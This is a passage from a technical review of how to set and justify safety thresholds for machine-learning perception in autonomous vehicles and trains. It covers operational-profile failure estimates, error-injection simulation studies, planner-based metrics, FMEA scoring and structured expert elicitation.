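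Most cells may contain no data. With 5,000 labelled points, at least 92% of the 62,500 cells would be empty. For each empty cell, Zhao and colleagues run the network on random points in the cell and treat its most common answer as correct. A network that gives the same wrong answer throughout a cell would therefore get an error rate of zero there, with no labelled data to reveal the mistake. They assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, and cite other research that may make this assumption unnecessary. Counting every empty cell as a failure would be safer, but would usually make the pmi too high to be useful.

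Zhao and colleagues estimate the operational profile with kernel density estimation, which places a small hill over each data point and adds up the hills. In this example the parameter that sets the width of the hills is 0.2, or 50 cells, so neighbouring cells get almost the same weight even if one is far more common in reality. The data must also be a random sample from operation. They concede that this is often untrue, because developers tend to collect similar amounts of data for every class, but they say the model can do without the assumption. A team would then need another source for the weights, such as records from similar vehicles.

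Errors in a cell's weight matter most where the model often fails. If sand clouds made up 1% of the images in the three-cell example, and murky water correspondingly less, the pmi would rise to 0.0096, nearly twice the target. To allow for such errors, the method calculates a variance for each product and adds a margin to the total. If the chance of meeting a sand cloud has a standard error of 0.0005 and all the other values are known exactly, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.00438 + 1.645 × 0.6 × 0.0005, or 0.0049.

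The margin may be too small when there are many cells. Zhao and colleagues add up the variances as if the errors in different cells were independent, but neighbouring cells take their weights from the same hills. For 100 equally bad cells with errors of the same size, the error of the sum is ten times that of one cell if the errors are independent, and 100 times if they all go in the same direction.

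### Real images and whole missions

Points in a square have two coordinates, but a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Splitting the range of each value in two would give 2³⁰⁷² cells, a 925-digit number. That is too many to test, and no collection of images is large enough to estimate how often images fall in each cell. A team has to test a sample of cells or describe the images with far fewer numbers, and either choice adds an error that is hard to measure.

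Zhao and colleagues reply that the lack of labelled data and the number of cells are inherent difficulties in assessing neural networks, which their method merely exposes. They describe their remedies as "preliminary/compromised solutions". The reply is partly fair, because people who run ordinary accuracy tests also assume, usually without saying so, that the test images represent operation. But an assessor still has to decide about a particular vehicle with incomplete evidence, even when the gap is clearly stated.

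The pmi also has to be converted into a failure rate per mission. As with recall per image, the result depends on whether the errors cluster. At ten images per second, a pmi of 0.001 means 36 errors an hour on average. The steering software could ignore these if they were isolated, but 36 errors in a row would last 3.6 seconds, and the vehicle could hit the pier in that time.

In the later guide, Zhao proposes that a team start with the vehicle as a whole, defining an error so that it corresponds to a system failure, taking the mix of inputs from real operation, and deriving the size of the changes from the system's specification. This would make the pmi more relevant, but Zhao adds that a team has to redo the modelling for each case.

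Dong and colleagues plot the vehicle's failure probabilities but have no target to compare them with, so the results cannot be judged a pass or a fail. Zhao's slides describe the argument as complete from the claim about the vehicle down to the test evidence, but incomplete across the vehicle's ML functions, because nobody had worked out the claims for the others.

### Wrong labels and run-time checks in the same sum

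A method from Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, uses ordinary tests on a representative sample instead of cells. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which, unlike the cell method, also accounts for wrong labels, use outside the operational design domain (ODD), and checks that catch errors at runtime.

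One example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. The chance that it misses a sign without a warning must not exceed 0.002, and the team must show this with 99.99% confidence. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, a rate of 0.002 would mean 200 misses, but to reach the required confidence, the component must miss fewer than 149.

Kläs and colleagues then change the assumptions one at a time. The car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. From fleet data and expert estimates, they assume that the component works outside its domain in 0.05% of cases, and since nobody can test all such cases, they count every one as a failure. A run-time check that flags doubtful answers makes the requirement easier to meet, and so does a position check that notices when the car has left Germany. The percentages below are the highest upper confidence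 limits on the miss rate that the test may produce:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | All labels correct | 0.1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car never leaves the domain | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| It is outside the domain in 0.05% of cases | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| A run-time check catches 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| A position check catches 49.5% of cases outside the domain | 0.25% | 0.15% |

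The label column is based on another worst-case assumption, that every wrong label hides a dangerous miss. The share of wrong labels is therefore subtracted from the permitted miss rate. In the simplest case, if 0.1% of labels are wrong, the permitted number of misses drops from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64.

Like the margin in the aircraft example, the subtraction gives a calculated limit on wrong labels in the test data but not in the training data. For a car without run-time checks, no test result can meet the target if 0.2% or more of the labels are wrong. With both checks, the limit is about 0.25%. These limits are harsh because many wrong labels are harmless, but a team that finds them too strict can check the labels of the images that matter most.

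The credit for the run-time check is less well supported. Kläs and colleagues assume that the check catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, and claim only 30% because the sample is small. But a network with 200 misses in 100,000 images has an upper limit of about 0.26% on its miss rate, so it would fail every row of the table. A better network would produce fewer misses on which to measure the check. If it produced 50 and the check caught 21, the team could claim only about 18%.

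The formula also assumes that the check catches 30% of the misses hidden by wrong labels, a figure nobody has measured. The check may also fail to flag a sign so dirty that the labellers overlooked it. If it caught none of the hidden misses, the limit in the third row would fall from 0.11% to 0.07%.

Kläs and colleagues recommend using software that tries to recognise unfamiliar images, but consider it questionable to quantify its effect, because no representative collection of images from outside the domain can exist. They do quantify the effect of the position check, because it is easier to estimate. They also mention biased samples and related images as problems, but work out the mathematics only for labels.

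The starting figure of 0.002 is an illustration. Kläs and colleagues assume that a target for the whole function exists and that a fault tree can divide it, so their method starts from a number that the underwater vehicle study lacked. The two methods could be combined by using the pmi from the cells in place of the miss rate from the test. A team would then have to account for wrong labels inside the cells too, since one mislabeled input affects every variant generated from it.

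### Extensions and challenges since 2025

Herd and colleagues keep the weighted sum but replace the tiny cells with situations that people can name, such as fog at dawn. These situations are few enough that people can count how often each occurs. This requires assuming that the detector fails at a steady rate within each situation, although one foggy morning can differ greatly from another.

The weighted estimate of recall for people is the same as the overall score because the weights come from the same images as the score. Weighting changes the estimate only when the mix of situations in operation differs from the mix in the test. If one person in ten appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate would fall from 0.65 to about 0.61. The weighted estimate does have about 21 times as much uncertainty, because it includes uncertainty about rare situations and about how often each situation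 occurs.

Herd and colleagues also update the estimates during operation. If the car assigns an 80% probability to one situation and 20% to another, a miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in the first and 0.2 in the second. When they deliberately assigned results from clear days to foggy dawns, the estimate for fog quickly became too optimistic because there were too few real observations to outweigh the false ones.

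Other researchers are also moving the calculation to runtime. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) use hazard analysis and fault trees to find the conditions that affect an object detector for automated parking. They combine these conditions with the uncertainty in the data and the model, and recalculate the expected performance as the surroundings change. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes how to update confidence in the safety argument itself.

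Such updates need detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to overrule a self-driving car. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed ones. A log that records only "four failures" could mean that the monitor missed anywhere from none to four dangerous situations. They prove limits on the confidence that each kind of log can justify, and find that even deliberately cautious use of the less detailed log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

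Their scenario also shows a difficulty with the run-time checks of Kläs and colleagues. When a monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so the team has to simulate it before judging whether the intervention was right. Salako and Muhammad also treat the independence of successive decisions as an approximation at best.

Researchers now also apply the operational profile to language models, where it is even harder to measure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds on the 2021 work. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. By a simple weighted average, a user who gives the model nine tasks of the first kind for each one of the second would get correct answers 87% of the time, and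 a user with the opposite mix 59%. The mixes in the paper's evaluation were also illustrations. Records of real use could replace them, but important tasks may be rare in those records, and privacy limits what a company can learn about each user.

In 2025, Zhao still considered it an open research question how to argue rigorously from a network's robustness to a claim about a whole safety-critical vehicle, and called for case studies that work through the entire argument. The University of Liverpool's *SOLITUDE*, the project behind the underwater vehicle study, had planned to demonstrate its safety argument on two real vehicles, a BlueRov and a Saab Seaeye Falcon, but the underwater results that Dong and colleagues published come from a simulator.

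## Ranking concerns by measuring which errors cause collisions

The failure probability for the underwater vehicle gives every misclassified image the same weight within its group, although only some misclassifications lead to an accident. To find out which errors cause collisions, engineers can run the whole driving system in a simulator, introduce one kind of perception error at a time and count the collisions. This is called a closed-loop test because the vehicle acts on what it perceives, and its actions change what it perceives next. In an open-loop or offline test, the detector processes recorded images, so a miss doesn't affect what happens next.

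A team that knows which errors cause collisions can work out which AI safety concerns need the strictest thresholds and the most test data.

### Injecting errors between perception and control

A simulator has the true position of every object, so engineers can alter the list of objects before it reaches the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. *CoPEM* (2022) expresses this as a sum:

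perceived world = true world + error

One part of the error model determines whether the vehicle detects an object, and the other draws errors in the object's measured properties, such as its position, from a probability distribution. Both parts can vary with the conditions. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) used such models to compare cameras, laser scanners and a combination of the two in virtual tests, without simulating the sensors themselves.

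Tests with perfect perception can miss collisions that perception errors would cause. In examples from *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020), a planner avoided every collision when it received perfect information but collided when the simulation included realistic errors.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of error in one scenario. A self-driving car has to cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights, passing through a gap between five cars that have right of way. The researchers completed 9,661 runs with injected errors and 8,695 without. The runs without injected errors still included ordinary sensor errors, and the published regression implies that about 1.3% of those runs ended in a collision.

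| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to normal runs | Reduction in the closest distance to another car |
|---|---|---|
| A car goes undetected | 5.20 | 1.42 m |
| Part of the view is blind | 4.92 | 1.85 m |
| All positions are rotated | 2.52 | 1.72 m |
| A car appears that does not exist | 2.23 | 1.60 m |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 | 1.11 m |
| Distances are too long or too short | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.52 m |

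The odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without. With an odds ratio of 5.20, the share of runs with a collision rises from 1.3% to about 6%.

Nascimento and colleagues note that the two columns rank the errors differently. An undetected car comes first by collisions but fifth by distance, and they argue that a team should use both measures because a smaller distance can reveal a danger that has not yet caused a collision. The argument is sensible, but their distance results look unreliable. In half of the runs with injection switched on, the software determined once, at the start, whether the error would occur, with a probability between 1% and 50%. The error occurred in an average of 18% of these runs, yet the closest distance fell by an average of 1.73 metres across all of them. If the other 82% resembled normal runs, the distance in the affected runs must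 have fallen by about 9.5 metres, which is impossible because the normal average was 8.62 metres. Something besides the injected errors must have differed between the two sets of runs.

The collision results are more believable, because error probabilities of 1% and 5% did not significantly change the odds. But the results understate the effect of an error that occurs. By the same calculation, about one in five runs with a permanent error ended in a collision.

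The ranking also depends on the size and direction of each error and on which car it affects. Rotating all positions by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision by a factor of 7.23, more than any other setting, whereas none of the rotations to the left had a significant effect. A team that tested only rotations to the left might therefore conclude that camera calibration hardly matters. Errors affecting the first car in the stream raised the odds sixfold, but errors affecting the third cut them to about a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout of the junction and the timing of the traffic.

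A team can also use error injection to help set a threshold, by increasing the error until the vehicle starts to collide. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) cites a study by Philipp and others of how much error a simple scenario tolerates. At the junction, a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision and one of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, so a limit on delay might lie between the two. But the shorter delay isn't proven safe, because its confidence interval includes a 55% increase in the odds.

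Tests that inject perception errors may not need photorealistic images. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) attributes this argument to researchers who used error models to estimate how often automatic emergency braking fails. The argument holds only if the error model reproduces the real distribution of errors, including how long misses last. If the real detector loses a car for two seconds, a team that injects only isolated misses will measure the wrong effect.

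### Comparing the plans made from true and detected objects

A cheaper approach is to check whether an error changes what the vehicle plans to do. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given a map and the surrounding objects. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure the difference between the two predictions:

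PKL = Σ D( p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects) ), summed over the future moments

Here p(x | objects) is the probability that the car will be at position x at a given moment. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) ), summed over all positions

Suppose the planner, given the true objects, puts a 90% probability on stopping before a crossing and 10% on driving through. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the probabilities are reversed, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or 1.76. If it misses a parked car and the probability of stopping falls only to 80%, the divergence is 0.04. If a miss doesn't change the probabilities, the divergence is zero. A recall score would count each of these as one miss.

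The metric can also rank individual objects. Philion and colleagues removed one object at a time from a scene and recalculated the divergence. Missing nearby or fast-moving vehicles raised it most, whereas the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a standard benchmark, hardly changed with the distance or speed of the missed vehicles. For 75 scenes on which the metrics disagreed, they also asked people online which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. People agreed with the planner-based metric in 79% of 730 responses. Some comments suggested that respondents had not understood the task, so this is modest support for the metric.

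The divergence measures changes in the car's plan but has no term for harm, so a detector that makes the car stop needlessly can score worse than one that makes it pass slightly too close to a cyclist. The calculation also assumes that other road users do not react to the car during those four seconds. Philion and colleagues recommend the metric as an alternative to task-independent scores, not as the only measure.

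The result also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises validating the planner first and comparing such scores only when they come from that same planner. A threshold on the score would therefore no longer be valid once the manufacturer updates the planner, even if the detector stays the same.

### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested which offline metrics predict how well a car drives. They trained eight types of laser-scanner detector and saved each after 36 and 72 hours of training, giving 16 detectors. They then ran each detector on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, keeping the planner (PlanT) and the rest of the driving system the same.

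They correlated each metric with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. A correlation of one would mean the offline metric predicts the driving result perfectly, and a correlation of zero would mean the two have no linear relationship.

| Offline metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
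|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Difference between the ends of planned paths | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours cautious cars, which complete less of the route.

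The two path metrics, which are planner-based, predicted collisions less well than the ordinary detection scores. Schreier and colleagues therefore warn against relying on planner-based metrics alone. The path metrics may have done worse because they measure only distance, so planning to stop two metres too early counts as much as stopping two metres too late. But Schreier and colleagues did not test Philion and colleagues' divergence metric, so their results are only indirect evidence against it.

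Sixteen detectors are also too few to separate the metrics reliably. If the detectors were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.75 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.907, and about 0.44 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.770. The detectors come in pairs of the same type, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The high correlations are less useful for ranking safety concerns than they look. A detector with twice the training probably improves in many ways at once, so almost any reasonable score will rise as collisions fall. The study does not show whether missed pedestrians, badly placed boxes or late detections cause the collisions. The correlations also don't provide a threshold, because they indicate which detectors lead to better driving but not whether that driving is good enough.

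The main advantage of offline metrics is speed. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate them for a detector and three days to drive the routes. A team can use these metrics to discard weak detectors, then test only the remaining few in the simulator.

### Better detection without fewer collisions

Schreier and colleagues used one planner and warned that others might react differently. Zhu, Qu and colleagues showed how much the planner matters in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026). They adapted existing detectors to a new vehicle's cameras and gave the detected objects to two planners, PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner, in 16-second simulated drives. The table shows the results for two of their three detectors and for a planner that receives the true objects. Detection quality is mean average precision for vehicles.

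| Source of the objects | Detection quality | At-fault collisions with PDM-Closed | At-fault collisions with Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector from a driving software package, unadapted | 0.204 | 19.9% | 26.9% |
| The same detector, adapted | 0.405 | 12.7% | 27.2% |
| Detector trained on nuScenes, unadapted | 0.029 | 25.8% | 38.3% |
| The same detector, adapted | 0.450 | 15.2% | 25.8% |
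| True objects | – | 6.9% | 29.5% |

Doubling the first detector's precision cut collisions by more than a third with PDM-Closed but made no difference with Diffusion Planner. Diffusion Planner collided more often when it was given the true objects than when it was given either adapted detector's output, so its own mistakes must cause many of the collisions. With PDM-Closed, the detector that scored 0.450 caused more collisions than the one that scored 0.405. A team that used Diffusion Planner to measure the effect of a perception concern could wrongly conclude that the concern was harmless, and would have to repeat the measurement after improving the planner.

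Other recent work also finds that offline scores can mislead. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found an even weaker relationship between offline and simulated driving results than earlier studies had reported. It tested models that plan as well as perceive, so the result does not directly contradict the 16-detector study. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving methods on two benchmarks. The overall offline score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving. The part that measures progress along the route had a correlation of 0.83, but the part that measures collisions had only 0.45. These figures are uncertain with only eight methods, but a good overall correlation does not guarantee that the safety part of a score is predictive.

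Collision counts also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. In many simulators, other cars repeat recorded movements and cannot brake for the test car. *AETHER* (2026) compares this recorded traffic with traffic that reacts. When the traffic could react, collisions that were not the test car's fault became much rarer for all four planners, while at-fault collisions did not change significantly. Almost all of the 200 no-fault vehicle collisions with recorded traffic were rear-end collisions. A team that counts every collision with recorded traffic would therefore give too much weight to false alarms that make the test car slow down, because the cars behind it cannot brake.

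A simulation can also contain collisions that no detector could prevent. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) reports that braking could not have prevented most of the collisions on 155 simulated routes. The experiment therefore counts preventable collisions separately, excluding side and rear impacts and cases where the need to brake arises too late. It measures only braking behaviour, because a separate program steers without reacting to other road users.

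To avoid depending on a planner, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard the car would have to brake or steer because of each error. For a missed stationary object straight ahead, their equations reduce to

required braking = v² / ( 2 × (R − v × t) )

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a missed car 100 metres away requires braking at 2.1 metres per second squared. If the car is still undetected at 30 metres, the figure is 8.3, which is close to an emergency stop. For false alarms, they add up the speed the car would lose. One phantom object that persisted for 19 seconds would have cost 7.2 metres per second.

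On two public data sets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for critical errors. This supports the view that most perception errors are harmless. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) also supports it, reporting a collision, a needless stop or a wrong destination in only 11 of 1,200 simulated runs. But the share of errors counted as harmless depends on those thresholds, and Kaul and colleagues present their metrics as a way to find errors worth examining, not as a substitute for closed-loop tests.

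### From measured errors to a ranking

These experiments rank errors, whereas a safety team has to rank concerns such as inaccurate labels or lack of robustness. To connect the two, the team can train or test the detector with and without the problem, record which additional errors appear and in which conditions, and inject those errors into the simulator. It then combines three numbers:

added collisions = share of encounters affected × additional misses in them × chance that such a miss causes a collision

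Suppose that concern A is poor robustness in fog, which adds five percentage points to the miss rate in fog, and that only 2% of encounters happen in fog. Concern B is inaccurate labels, which add half a point in all encounters. Over all encounters, A adds 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points and B adds 0.5, so B causes five times as many additional misses, even though A's effect in fog is ten times as large as B's. For a train that may fail on at most 1% of demands, B alone would account for half of the allowed failures.

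The simulator supplies the last number, which can reverse the order again:

| | Concern A: fog | Concern B: labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters affected | 2% | 100% |
| Additional misses in those encounters | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| Additional misses overall | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Chance that such a miss causes a collision (invented) | 60% | 10% |
| Additional collisions overall | 0.06 points | 0.05 points |

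A miss in fog might be more dangerous because the detector has less time to find the person in a later image. With these figures, A is slightly worse than B, but the difference is too small to rely on. If fog affected 1.5% of encounters instead of 2%, B would be worse.

Measuring A takes far fewer encounters in fog than in ordinary traffic. If the detector normally misses 1% of people, A raises its overall miss rate from 1% to 1.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 163,000 encounters with the problem and as many without it. In fog alone, the rate rises from 1% to 6%, and about 210 of each are enough. The team can then multiply the increase by the share of encounters in fog, as Zhao and colleagues do with their cells. The team can't reduce the sample this way for B, and needs about 7,700 encounters of each kind.

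The calculation treats the concerns as separate, although they can make each other worse. If labellers overlook people in fog, correcting the labels also improves robustness, so adding up the two effects counts some misses twice. The team can test the most important pairs together, but it cannot test all 231 pairs that the 22 concerns form.

### Severity tables and integrity levels

Most teams lack these measurements and rank risks by category instead. They place each failure in a table by severity and likelihood, and deal first with those that are both most severe and most likely. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes ranking vehicle camera failures by this combination of probability and severity. A table is quick to fill in and keeps severity visible. But a category such as "rare" can cover both one encounter in 100 and one in 1,000,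 so a table might not distinguish concerns whose effects differ tenfold.

Integrity levels rank functions in a similar way. The car industry's version, ASIL, is based on the severity of harm, exposure to it, and controllability, or how easily people can avoid the harm once something goes wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies these factors to an AI model and recommends that reviewers check whether the rigour of the evidence matches the criticality. This is a good rule for deciding how much evidence a detector needs as a whole, but it doesn't help much in ranking the concerns about that detector, because wrong labels, poor robustness and data drift all affect the same function and so get the same level.

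### AI Hazard Management

safe.trAIn adapted the list of concerns for its train from *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023). That paper's framework classifies 24 "AI hazards" by when they arise in the life cycle, by how a team can assess them (technical metrics, social judgement or a review of the development process), and by whether they concern the AI system alone or the whole application. A team can use this classification to decide when to act, how, and whom to involve.

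As in the safe.trAIn method, the team drops irrelevant hazards, tests the rest against acceptance criteria and works to reduce those that fail. The criteria should reflect the consequences of an error. For example, missing a diagnosis may be more serious than wrongly rejecting a job applicant. If the team cannot reduce a hazard to a tolerable level, the developers must add other safeguards.

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate the process with a neural network that detects power line faults, which can cause wildfires. They assessed four hazards in four hours of interviews with the project's lead data scientist and domain expert. They excluded discriminatory bias because the data contain only voltages and currents, and judged attacks extremely unlikely, but kept poor robustness to noisy measurements, lack of transparency for users, and data drift. They did not set numerical limits or rank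 the three remaining hazards. The framework separates relevant from irrelevant hazards and tolerable from intolerable ones, but has no measure for deciding which of two intolerable hazards to treat first.

Schnitzer and colleagues warn that treating one hazard can worsen another, because a model trained to be more robust may perform less well overall. Suppose that retraining on foggy images eliminates concern A but adds 0.2 points of misses in clear weather. The detector then misses 0.1 points fewer people because of fog but about 0.2 points more elsewhere, so the total rises. A team should therefore rank the available remedies as well as the concerns.

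### When a severity of 10 equals a severity of 2

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) gives each possible failure a single number. Engineers list the ways a component or process can fail and give each failure three scores from 1 to 10: severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A high detection score means that the failure is hard to notice in time. They multiply the scores to get the risk priority number:

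RPN = S × O × D

The priority number lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies this method to a model that looks for tumours in scans. In one example, an error scores 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 10 for detection because it would be very hard to notice. Multiplying these scores gives a priority number of 240.

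Including detection is useful for ML, since a detector's misses often produce no error message. But multiplying the scores can hide severity:

| Failure of a train's obstacle detector (invented scores) | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a person lying on the track | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Slows the train briefly for a plastic bag | 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 |

The number gives a possible death and a short delay the same priority. If an engineer raises the detection score of the plastic bag failure from 5 to 6, its number rises to 120 and it ranks first. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Risk Assessment using Fuzzy Theory* (2020) also criticizes the method for treating the three factors as equally important.

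Multiplying the scores also treats a severity of 10 as five times worse than a severity of 2, although the scale only ranks it as worse. If each step on the occurrence scale stands for a tenfold increase in frequency, going from 2 to 4 makes a failure 100 times more common but only doubles its priority number. In the calculation for concerns A and B, by contrast, every factor is a share or a probability, so the product is a number of collisions.

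The scores also vary between teams. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) notes that companies, projects and products have their own scoring tables, so a limit of 100 may mean different things in different companies. Records of past failures can make the scores less arbitrary. In *FMEA Based Risk Assessment of Component Failure Modes in Industrial Radiography* (2016), the team could score occurrence from a regulator's inspections and a servicing company's files. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes models trained on 1,532 recorded failures to predict the scores. Makers of new obstacle detectors have no such records, so they depend on expert scoring.

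A team can rank failures by severity first and use the other two scores only to break ties, rather than multiplying all three. The person on the track then always ranks above the plastic bag. This rule can be too rigid, since it also ranks an almost impossible death above a serious injury that happens every month. A team that can estimate real frequencies should use those instead.

### Do requirements reveal the priorities?

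Zeller and Schnitzer write that defining verifiable requirements, as the method used in safe.trAIn does, lets a team prioritise the concerns that are particularly critical for its application. They do not publish a ranking of the 22 concerns or describe how to derive one. Their results group the concerns by the evidence available, so corner cases would have remained open whether they caused half of all collisions or hardly any.

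Suppose a team allows the detector to lose up to three points of recall in fog (concern A) and up to one point because of wrong labels (concern B). Recall drops by five points in fog, which exceeds the limit, and by half a point because of wrong labels, which does not. The team would work on fog, although wrong labels add five times as many misses overall.

Suppose the team instead allows each concern to add at most 0.2 percentage points to the miss rate over all encounters. Fog affects 2% of encounters, so the limit there is 0.2 / 0.02 = 10 points, and A passes. Wrong labels affect every encounter, so their limit is 0.2 points, and B fails. These requirements identify the concern that adds more misses because the limits account for the share of encounters each concern affects. To rank the concerns by collisions, the team would also have to account for the chance that a miss causes one.

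The claim is therefore true only if the thresholds already reflect each concern's effect on the whole system. Schnitzer and colleagues call for this, writing that teams should always set requirements for metrics in relation to the safety requirements of the overall system. Writing requirements still helps a team prioritise, because it replaces a vague concern such as "lack of robustness" with one specific enough to test in a simulator, such as "fog adds five points of misses". But when nobody can determine the effect on the system and experts have to choose the thresholds, they rank the concerns by deciding how strict to make each limit, so the requirements only record the experts' ranking.

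## Who sets the threshold when no calculation can: teams and expert judgement

When a threshold can't be calculated and experts have to choose it, the result depends on who they are and how they choose. Zeller and Schnitzer recommend that domain experts, safety engineers and AI specialists choose it together. For a train, the domain expert is someone who knows railway operation, such as a driver or an operations manager. The same mix of people takes part in the other steps of the train method. Schnitzer and colleagues add that no single way of determining a threshold suits every metric.

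### What each person can contribute

A team using the train method makes judgements at five points. The table gives examples of what each person is likely to know that the others don't.

| Decision | Railway expert | Safety engineer | ML specialist | Independent assessor adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the concerns | Where people cross the line and what they wear | Which failures can lead to an accident | Which weaknesses this type of model has | A check that nobody dropped a concern for convenience |
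| Stopping the decomposition | Which conditions on the line really differ | Whether the sub-goals still cover the whole concern | Whether any metric can measure a sub-goal | A test of whether an outsider can follow the argument |
| Choosing metrics | Which errors matter at which distance | How the metric relates to the safety function | What an average score conceals | A check that the team chose the metric before it saw the results |
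| Setting thresholds | How often a condition occurs | How much of the permitted risk is still available | How much scores vary between training runs | A judgement on whether the reason supports the number |
| Judging the evidence | Whether the tests resemble real service | Whether other safeguards cover the gaps | Whether test data leaked into training | A decision by someone who gains nothing from approval |

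The ML specialist knows best what score the detector can reach, which helps the team judge whether a requirement is realistic but is a poor basis for choosing it. The assessor should not choose the number either, because then nobody independent would be left to check it. It makes more sense for the safety engineer and the railway expert to propose a limit and for the ML specialist to explain what the metric can detect.

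safe.trAIn has a similar division of work for validating the system's behaviour. According to Zeller, developers first make each component's inputs and outputs observable, in proportion to the component's influence on safety. They then add methods for explaining its outputs, where these are possible and meaningful. Finally, a domain expert, supported by a perception specialist, validates the behaviour in detail and has to show that the system is suitable for use. They ask whether it does the right things for the right reasons.

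One of the project's experiments shows why this takes two people. Engineers measured how strongly two concepts, a vehicle on the rails and a human on the rails, influenced a model's "obstacle" class. Both had an influence, but with identical scores, which Zeller interprets as a sign that the class responds to a context they share. A perception specialist can recognise this from the scores, and a railway expert can say whether people also appear on the line without that context, for example when they climb down from a platform.

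The rule sensibly puts the railway expert in charge, but it doesn't produce a threshold. The expert can't tell from watching the system behave correctly in many scenes whether it fails in 1% of encounters or 3%, so the team still needs the safety engineer and a statistical test.

Neither of the two papers on the train method describes a team agreeing on a number. Bringing the right people together is not enough, since SMIRK's reviewers overlooked two conflicting limits on missed sequences. Other fields have developed more formal procedures.

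### Structured elicitation, step by step

Expert elicitation is a structured way of obtaining estimates from experts and combining them. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, report that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and that a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. A typical procedure has five steps:

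1. **Training.** A facilitator explains the questions, and the experts practise giving probabilities on examples with known answers. They also check the wording. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the experts revised several of the questions before answering them.
2. **Private estimates.** Each expert answers alone and writes down the reasons. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses these four questions to reduce overconfidence.
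3. **Discussion.** The experts see all the estimates, usually without names, and compare reasons.
4. **Revised estimates.** Each expert answers again in private.
5. **Combination.** The facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

The team should ask the panel for the missing facts, such as how many dangerous encounters happen in fog, and calculate as much of the threshold from them as it can. Later measurements can show whether an expert was right about a fact like this, but they can't prove that a robustness threshold of 0.85 was correct. The people responsible for the train still have to decide how much risk is tolerable.

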